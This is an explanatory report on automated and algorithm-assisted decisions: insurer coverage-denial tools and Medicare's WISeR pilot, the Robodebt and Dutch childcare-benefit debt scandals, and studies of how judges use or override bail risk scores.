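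UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide for planning care and that physicians make the denials under Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) discusses the tool's use by care coordinators, the staff who follow a patient's progress. By UnitedHealth's account, the prediction is a recommendation to staff. But if staff risked discipline for departing from it, the prediction was binding in practice, no matter who signed the denial.

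A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed part of the case in 2025. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case is therefore more about who made the decisions than about how accurate the program was, and the families could win or lose regardless of how good its predictions were.

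In March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the families on six of seven disputed categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset to mid-September the deadline for the families' expert evidence, which is meant to support treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). As of late September, no court had ruled on whether physicians or the algorithm made the decisions.

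### Cigna's batches of claims

The insurer Cigna faces a separate lawsuit in California over a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match Cigna's rules. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials. The complaint alleges that doctors signed them in batches at about one a second, as Potter reports, and denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022.

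Doctors would need 100 hours to sign 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the allegation is true, the doctors signed the denials without judging each case.

Cigna has replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost tests and procedures, and that it reviews bills only after patients have received the care. If a plan never covers a test for a given diagnosis, reading the whole file might not change the answer. But a reviewer who signs a batch of denials without reading the files will miss any that show the doctor entered the wrong diagnosis code or the patient had a second condition that justified the test.

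### WISeR and companies that earn a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. Since January 2026 it has been testing broader requirements in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and repairs to fractured vertebrae.

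The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) gives the reasons for the model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cites estimates that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted and argues that unnecessary operations harm patients. An earlier prior-authorization scheme for non-emergency ambulances saved about $650 million over four years and did not measurably harm quality of care or access to it. CMS also tried to choose services that can wait.

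The company may approve a request without a person looking at it, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to speak to a reviewer. Only a denied claim can be appealed, not the refusal itself, so the doctor must first carry out the procedure and bill Medicare. If the refusal was on grounds of medical necessity, the doctor must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare will probably not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill therefore can't reach the appeal stage.

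The companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves on requests it never pays for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Courthouse News that their share is up to 20%. CMS reduces the payment for poor quality, but only by 5–10%, according to records that EFF obtained by suing the agency. For a hypothetical $5,000 procedure and a 20% share, a company that approves the request earns nothing. A company that refuses it earns $1,000 if Medicare never pays, or $900 after the largest penalty. The company that refuses loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal, so its income is most secure when patients give up.

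CMS audits the companies and can demand corrections, and it started doing so within weeks. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the agency's letters to four of the six companies. Decisions were due within three days, but in February New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters. EFF's records show that one request waited 83 days and that Washington's contractor refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Ohio's contractor told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything until the software was ready.

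Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, but doctors' comments in EFF's records describe patients in severe pain while they waited for spinal procedures. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved. These reports come from people with reason to dislike the programme, but CMS's own letters support their accounts of delay.

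Accounts also differ on who decides, so it is unclear whom a patient would need to persuade. According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. In Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an anonymous engineer claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI matters little.

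In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. Opponents may try again through the next spending bill, because the current funding law expires on 11 December.

| | nH Predict | Cigna's PxDx | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the denial | A physician, according to UnitedHealth | A Cigna doctor | A clinician must review each refusal, and a Medicare contractor denies any later claim |
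| Time spent on review | Not public | About a second per claim, allegedly | Three-day target for a reply, with no figure for the clinician's own time |
| Consequence of departing from the output | Possible discipline for missing the 1% target | Not public | Not public for clinicians, but their company earns nothing from an approval |

### Why most appeals succeed and most denials may still be right

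The health policy research organisation KFF gives the latest full counts for Medicare Advantage in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denied and appealed | About 470,000 (11.5% of denials) |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) |
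| Denied and never appealed | About 3.6 million |

As with asylum appeals, the 80.7% is not the error rate for all denials. Patients with a doctor willing to do the paperwork are more likely to appeal, while some with an equally strong case are too ill to appeal.

If every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld one was correct, the overall error rate could still be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%. It would be about 9% (380,000 out of 4.1 million) if none of the 3.6 million unchallenged denials was wrong, and about 98% if all of them were.

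An overturned denial wasn't always a mistake either. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that insurers also have a reason to give in. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the plan's public quality rating.

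A random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those people appeal. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) sampled denials from one week in 2019 and found that 13% of denied prior-authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026*. That year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. The sample is old and covers only 15 large insurers, but it shows how much the two figures can differ.

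The "90% error rate" that news stories attribute to nH Predict has the same weakness. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, fewer than two in every 1,000 denials were shown to be wrong.

There is better evidence of a problem with denials of admission to nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, examined admission requests at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. Insurers therefore overturned about 17% of all the denials (0.18 × 0.95), and might have overturned more if more had been appealed. NaviHealth, which handled half of the requests, denied 14%, compared with 11% when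 insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the appealed naviHealth denials.

UnitedHealth itself reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Missing documents could explain some of these reversals, but an insurer that reverses nearly all appealed denials should ask why its reviewers issue so many. The inspector general's figures don't show whether nH Predict was responsible, because they cover admission to a facility, while Lokken's case is about when a stay should end.

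Figures for 2025 are less complete because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The rise in the denial rate from 7.7% does not necessarily mean insurers became stricter. KFF weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's membership, and UnitedHealth, the largest, receives few requests per member but denies a high share of them.

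### What a successful appeal restores

The harm from PxDx is easier to reverse than the harm from the other two systems. The patient has already had the test, so Cigna can undo most of the loss by paying the bill later. By then, the patient may have spent months disputing the bill or avoided another test for fear of being billed again.

A denial before treatment is harder to remedy. Denials of stays in rehabilitation hospitals, long-term care hospitals and nursing facilities delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. The Medicare Rights Center, citing the inspector general's findings, reports that people who appealed nursing-facility denials waited about six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more. A frail patient can lose strength while waiting in a hospital bed, and many plans charge members for each extra day there. Even if the insurer approves therapy in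 the second week, the patient may not recover as well as they might have with earlier therapy.

Ending a stay too early carries similar risks. If UnitedHealth loses in court, it can compensate Lokken's family for the care they bought. Another family might not have been able to afford that care, and if their relative went home too weak to climb the stairs and fell, a later payment could not undo the fall. A patient who stays in the facility while appealing risks having to pay for those days if the appeal fails, so the right to challenge a discharge is more useful to people with savings.

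Patients refused under WISeR can usually still get the treatment later, because CMS picked services that are not emergencies, though they can't get back weeks spent in pain. But unnecessary spinal surgery is harder to undo than a refusal to pay for it. This is the best argument for checking such requests in advance, but it only supports checks that are quick and mostly right.

Few patients or doctors use the available remedies. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which health-care providers' appeals cost about half as much as the denied revenue. A hospital may reasonably decide that a small claim isn't worth appealing, although the patient may have much more at stake.

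### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states now require a person to make the denial. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI an insurer uses must consider the patient's own records, not only group data. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent judgement.

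These laws mostly apply to insurance that states regulate, which excludes Medicare and many large employers' plans. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* contrasts people whom state law protects from denial by AI alone with those in WISeR, where companies profit from refusals. Texas and Arizona have both groups. The paper slightly overstates the contrast, because WISeR also requires a clinician to review refusals. But the state laws don't regulate how WISeR pays its contractors.

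No published study has measured whether the state laws changed how often insurers deny care. The new federal figures for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and for plans sold through the federal marketplace begin in 2025, the year California's law took effect, so they include no earlier year to compare. A useful study would compare denials and overturned denials before and after each law took effect, in states with and without such a law.

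Medicare Advantage provides indirect evidence about the effect of human review. In June 2024, federal rules already required a physician or another suitable professional to review medical-necessity denials. Yet when patients appealed nursing-facility denials issued that month, insurers overturned 95% of them. Denials might have been worse without the rule, but insurers still issued many that they would not defend.

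The wording of a law affects how easily an insurer can comply without changing anything. If a law only names who must decide, a doctor who signs a batch of denials unread may appear to satisfy it. Arizona's requirement of individual review rules that out on paper, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of how long each review took. Texas's ban on partial automation is stricter still, but it raises the harder question of whether software that only selects which requests a doctor should examine has already played a part in the denial.

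## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Welfare agencies in Australia and the Netherlands demanded that people repay benefits they had mostly spent. Both governments later cancelled the debts and returned the money they had collected. Decisions about money look easy to reverse because an agency can refund exactly what it took. These two cases, which involved about 433,000 Australians and some 42,000 Dutch parents, show whether a refund is enough to reverse such a decision.

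### How income averaging creates a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated search for overpaid benefits that became known as Robodebt. The department compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Employers often reported one total for the whole tax year, but by law a benefit depends on what the person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

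Mia, a hypothetical student, lives on benefits from July to December and truthfully declares that she earns nothing. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. When the Australian tax year ends in June, her employer reports A$26,000 for 13 fortnights of work. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job.

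To keep the sums simple, assume that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| While Mia was on benefits | Income per fortnight | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$550 | A$7,150 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$100 | A$1,300 |
| False overpayment | | A$450 | A$5,850 |

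Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435. Mia owes nothing.

Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It is unlikely to do so for people without standard full-time hours, or for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year, as social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017. He later told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that at the time he could hardly believe the government was using it.

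### How the department removed its own checks

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but only to choose files for review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if a difference between the records remained unexplained, required the employer to give details.

In place of these reviews, the department began to treat the employer's total as enough to raise a debt unless the recipient disproved it, according to a Royal Commission's overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A Royal Commission is a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. Someone in Mia's position would receive a letter telling her to go online and explain the difference. If she did not reply, the system averaged her income. It could also average her income if she correctly confirmed that she had earned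 A$26,000 that year, and it did not warn her that her answer would lead to a debt.

To avoid the debt, she needed evidence of her pay from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand the documents itself.

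The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It sent many letters to old addresses. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be calculated by averaging. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

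The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

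### Why successful appeals changed so little

Few recipients were in a position to contest a debt. The notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see that the department had attributed income to them for weeks when they had none. Appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also took confidence and time. Some people paid money they did not owe because they could not gather the evidence or face the dispute.

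Those who did appeal sometimes won. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the question for everyone. Instead, it corrected each debt as the tribunal directed and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

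The government received legal warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a paper stating that the plan would need new legislation. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet, it no longer mentioned averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

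Charities and journalists described the false debts in detail in December 2016 and January 2017. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but the two departments misled him about the legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited that report against their critics.

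In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that income averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had the advice finalised. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. The government gave in only after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, rejected averaging that September. It settled a second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and in November it stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

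### What Australia has paid back

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money and cancel what people still owed. Roughly 52,000 people had paid nothing, so cancellation removed their whole financial loss. The other 381,000 had been without their money for months or years.

A class action settled in 2021 added A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest and notes that it included legal costs. It averaged less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

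The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement and approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, minus A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation and some smaller payments.

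People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, usually without giving evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, with limits of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for most other non-financial harm. Bereaved relatives who became ill can also claim if the debt contributed materially to the death.

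About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is less than a third of those who received an unlawful debt. Others may also have been harmed but not registered, because people had to hear about the settlement and apply by a deadline. One objector told the court that the people the scheme had hurt were the least likely to understand that they needed to register.

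An individual assessment also puts the burden of proof back on the recipient. Another objector pointed out that people who could not afford a doctor at the time have no medical record of what the debt did to them. Beach thought the conditions reasonable because the fund is limited. The fixed payment helps people with no records, but the people harmed most severely have the most to prove.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are expected to begin in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in late 2016 may wait more than eleven years for full compensation. In September 2026 the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and from the income test for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Recipients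 on benefits must still report changes in their bank balances, which can affect their benefit payments.

The Australian government promised that the budget package containing Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through that scheme, but SBS puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### A risk model, a harsh rule and suspicious officials

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account after the year ends. For more than a decade it wrongly demanded repayment from parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Software caused only part of the harm, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal.

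From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score how likely each application was to be wrong. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, so the model influenced who had to defend their claim, but it did not calculate the debt. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials did not learn why the model had flagged a parent. Until 2018 the score also depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory.

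The debts were large because the authority interpreted benefits law to mean that parents who could not show they had paid their full share of childcare costs lost the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year. The state pays €12,000, and a parent pays €3,000 but has receipts for only €2,500. If the authority reduced her benefit in proportion to the proven costs, she would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay €12,000, and the authority could demand the same for other years.

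Officials made further decisions that no model required. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred those parents from repayment plans based on what they could afford.

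| Cause | What it contributed | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model | Directed checks at some parents, partly by nationality | Officials would still have investigated whole groups on suspicion |
| All-or-nothing recovery | Turned small gaps in paperwork into debts of thousands of euros | Parents with a missing receipt would have owed little |
| Officials' decisions | Stopped benefits without individual evidence and refused affordable repayment plans | Fewer families would have lost their benefit or fallen into unpayable debt |

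The all-or-nothing rule was probably the main reason the debts were ruinous. A parent whom the model had wrongly flagged could have coped if the check had led to a bill for only €400.

### How Dutch parents lost in court

Australian tribunals ruled for recipients, but the department ignored the rulings' wider meaning. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, so parents could win an appeal only if they found every missing document. The authority also took a long time over objections and sometimes gave judges incomplete files. The court changed its position in October 2019, and two years later admitted it had held to the strict reading for too long.

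Warnings from outside the courts also had little effect. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the families who had used the childminding agency were treated and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a tax authority lawyer who later became the minister in charge of repairing the damage, had told managers much the same in an internal memo that March. They did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020.

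### Dutch compensation by 2026

About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen. Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament's publication, records that two years later the agency handling the claims had assessed them all, although a small number of parents were hard to reach. Each parent the agency recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000.

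The Dutch government told the senate that recognised victims received about €40,400 each on average, and that the total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply about 42,000 recognised victims. Some 60% of them received exactly €30,000, so the other 40% must have received about €56,000 on average.

The government also cancelled victims' public debts and paid their arrears on private ones. Families that used every scheme except the one for additional damage received an average of about €117,500 each in money and support, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen.

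A flat minimum spares parents from proving every loss, which matters when missing paperwork caused the original problem. It also gives a parent who lost €2,000 the same €30,000 as one who lost €28,000. The senators asked how often the payments exceeded the real damage. The government answered with the amounts it had paid, which don't show how often this happened.

Parents who lost more than they received can claim additional damages, but this part of the compensation process is unfinished. By 1 March 2026, 1,069 parents had chosen the MijnHerstel ("my recovery") route, according to a government letter published by 1848. In the letter, the government acknowledges that repeated changes to the routes led some parents to wait in case a better one appeared. Another 286 parents applied in the two months after the 31 March deadline, as Officiële Bekendmakingen reports, and the authority considers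 the circumstances before accepting or rejecting a late claim.

### What the refunds could not restore

For someone with savings who paid a false debt of A$500, a refund with interest was close to a full remedy, apart from the lost time and worry. But benefits go mainly to people with little money to spare, and the Dutch debts could exceed what a family lived on for months.

A debt that someone can't pay causes other losses while it remains in force. A parent who uses rent money to repay the tax authority may fall behind on rent and lose her home. The Dutch scheme can later pay what she owed the landlord, but it can't restore the tenancy once another family has moved in. Her children may also have changed schools.

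Harm to health is even harder to reverse. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and their mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, took part in the legal proceedings. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented. He called the suffering ongoing and concluded that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for it. The settlement can cover funeral costs and compensate a relative for psychiatric illness.

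The Dutch government has had to create separate schemes for children, former partners and surviving relatives, according to a progress report by Palmen (2026). Parents say the pressure of debt broke up their marriages. The most serious allegation is that the authorities took children away because of the debt. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2021.

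That number is not a count of children removed because of the scandal. Families with money trouble have more contact with child protection services anyway, and when Statistics Netherlands compared the victims with similar families in 2022, it found no sign that the scandal had raised the average likelihood of child protection measures. The debt may still have been decisive for some families, and compensation ten years later does not restore the years those parents and children spent apart.

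Both governments could and did reverse their decisions, but how far this undid the harm depended on what else people had lost before the refund. Much of that loss occurred because the governments collected the money before resolving the disputes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian agency stop recovering a debt while the recipient contests it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. The Australian Government accepted the Commission's 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

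### How much of the blame belongs to automation

BTW Media, a trade site, argues that Robodebt's decisive flaw predated its software. An annual income total from an employer could show that a file was worth checking, but dividing it by 26 could not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, whether a computer or a clerk did the division. The scheme's history supports this argument, since in 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff used the same employer totals to raise debts against people who did not respond. The Dutch recovery rule did not require software either.

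Automation greatly increased the scale of these checks. Robodebt's first plan covered 866,857 differences between tax and benefit records, which compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, enough to cover them all in about 43 weeks. By the time the first complaints reached the press, the system had contacted more people than officers used to contact in several years.

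The expected savings also depended on using few staff. An officer who phoned Mia would have learned within a minute that she was a student until December. Removing that conversation was a policy decision by ministers and managers, but it made financial sense only with software to replace the officers.

The debts were therefore wrong because of law and policy, though in Australia automation was much of the reason there were so many. The case against the software is weaker in the Netherlands, because officials examined the flagged applications themselves. More human review at that stage would have helped parents whom the model had flagged unfairly, but not Fatma. An official who read her whole file carefully would still have found €500 without a receipt and, as the courts then understood the law, demanded €12,000.

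## Officials who may overrule a risk score or a prediction

Letting officials overrule a program helps people only if the officials overrule it in the right cases. Researchers have tested whether bail judges, child-protection hotline screeners and job-centre caseworkers do so. These officials can reject the program's output, but the defendants, families and jobseekers it concerns can't.

### What a bail score tells a judge

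After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial without payment, set cash bail or order detention. A defendant who can't pay the bail may stay in jail.

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if it predicts violent crime.

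A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the formula together, and it reflects local policy and resources. Defendants with identical scores can therefore receive different recommendations in different counties.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Judges also read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and a defence lawyer sometimes tells them about the defendant's job and family.

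The score estimates what a defendant would do if released, but not how much bail would change that. Suppose Carl and Dean, two invented defendants, each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would cut Carl's chance to 5% but Dean's only to 28%. If a new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and the harm of bail itself as 0.10, the expected loss from releasing either man is 0.30. With bail, it is 0.15 for Carl (0.10 + 0.05) and 0.38 for Dean (0.10 + 0.28). The judge should therefore set bail for Carl and release Dean, although their scores are the same.

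An override can therefore be right even when the prediction is accurate. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would account for what happens under each possible decision, but they have not built one for courts to use.

### Experiments with members of the public

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people online and paid them more for accurate predictions. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group also saw a program's estimates. Those participants still predicted less accurately than the program. Across the experiment, more confident participants tended to predict less accurately.

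Participants also used the program differently depending on the defendant's race. Its advice to raise an estimate had 25.9% more influence when the defendant was black. When participants departed from the program's estimate, they were 36.4% more likely to go higher for black defendants than for white ones. If judges behaved this way, a program that treated both groups alike could still lead to unequal decisions.

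A later experiment with 2,140 people found that risk scores changed how people weighed risk as well as how they estimated it (Green and Chen 2020, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*). The score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made their decisions react more sharply to the risk they perceived. Two people who both put a defendant's risk at 40% could therefore differ in how likely they were to detain the defendant, depending on whether they had seen a score. This change in how participants weighed risk increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a parallel task about government loans for home improvements, the score made participants more cautious at every level of risk and cut lending by 8.3%.

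None of the participants was deciding about a real person's freedom. Green and Chen point out that judges share many of the public's biases but also have training, a public reputation and more information about each case.

### What judges did after US reforms

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. According to Green and Chen's 2019 paper, the program recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then began to fall back.

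Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a reform added recommendations to the risk levels they already had access to. The reform advised them not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) finds that lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50% relative to high-risk cases, which got no such advice. Some of the rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the advice itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

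Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The score gave judges almost no new information about them, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed official advice.

Analyses of Kentucky's program disagree about its effect on racial disparities. The one that Green and Chen cite found no effect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite another which found that the racial gap widened. Judges in whiter counties followed the program more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

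These studies show how judges responded to the advice but not whether their overrides were right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether overrides were right, using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

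A strict judge releases fewer defendants, so fewer offend after release. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what the program would have achieved at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from outcomes under the most lenient judges.

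On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants. If the program had chosen which 83 to release, about two fewer would have missed court or faced a new arrest. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

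The other 10% of judges did better than the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, so their override rates would not have identified them. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the program considered. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release before trial.

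The study can estimate the share of judges who are skilled but can't reliably identify them. It also assesses accuracy by the only goal that local law allows, preventing missed court dates and new crimes, so it doesn't measure the harm detention does to the defendant.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers including Imai and Greiner ran trials that randomly determined whether a judge saw the PSA. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from Dane County, covering about 40% of the cases in that trial. Imai and colleagues analysed a trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from a file, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer.

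| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judges' decisions that differed from the recommendation when they could not see it | 30% | 58% |
| Decisions that differed when they could see it | 25% | 52% |
| Usual direction of the difference | Judges more lenient | Judges harsher |
| Releases without cash bail, before and after adding the score | 75% and 74% | 18% and 24% |

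Judges' decisions in Dane County agreed with the program in 75% of cases when they saw the score and in 70% when they didn't, so the 75% figure alone would overstate their reliance on the program. Seeing the score raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places.

In Dane County, judges made errors at essentially the same rate with and without the score. The researchers counted a decision as an error if the judge released someone who then missed court or offended, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither if released. The best rule they found, which showed judges the score mainly in cases with several high ratings, would have prevented only about one error in every 100 cases.

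Following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to judges, especially for non-white defendants. The data favour the judges if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. When the comparison is with releasing someone who then misses a court date, the threshold is 1.63 times. Below these thresholds, the data don't clearly favour either the judges or the PSA.

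The researchers also asked a language model, Llama 3, to decide from the facts the PSA uses. It too set unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is several generations old and did not see the police officer's account, so this is weak evidence about what a current model with the full file would do.

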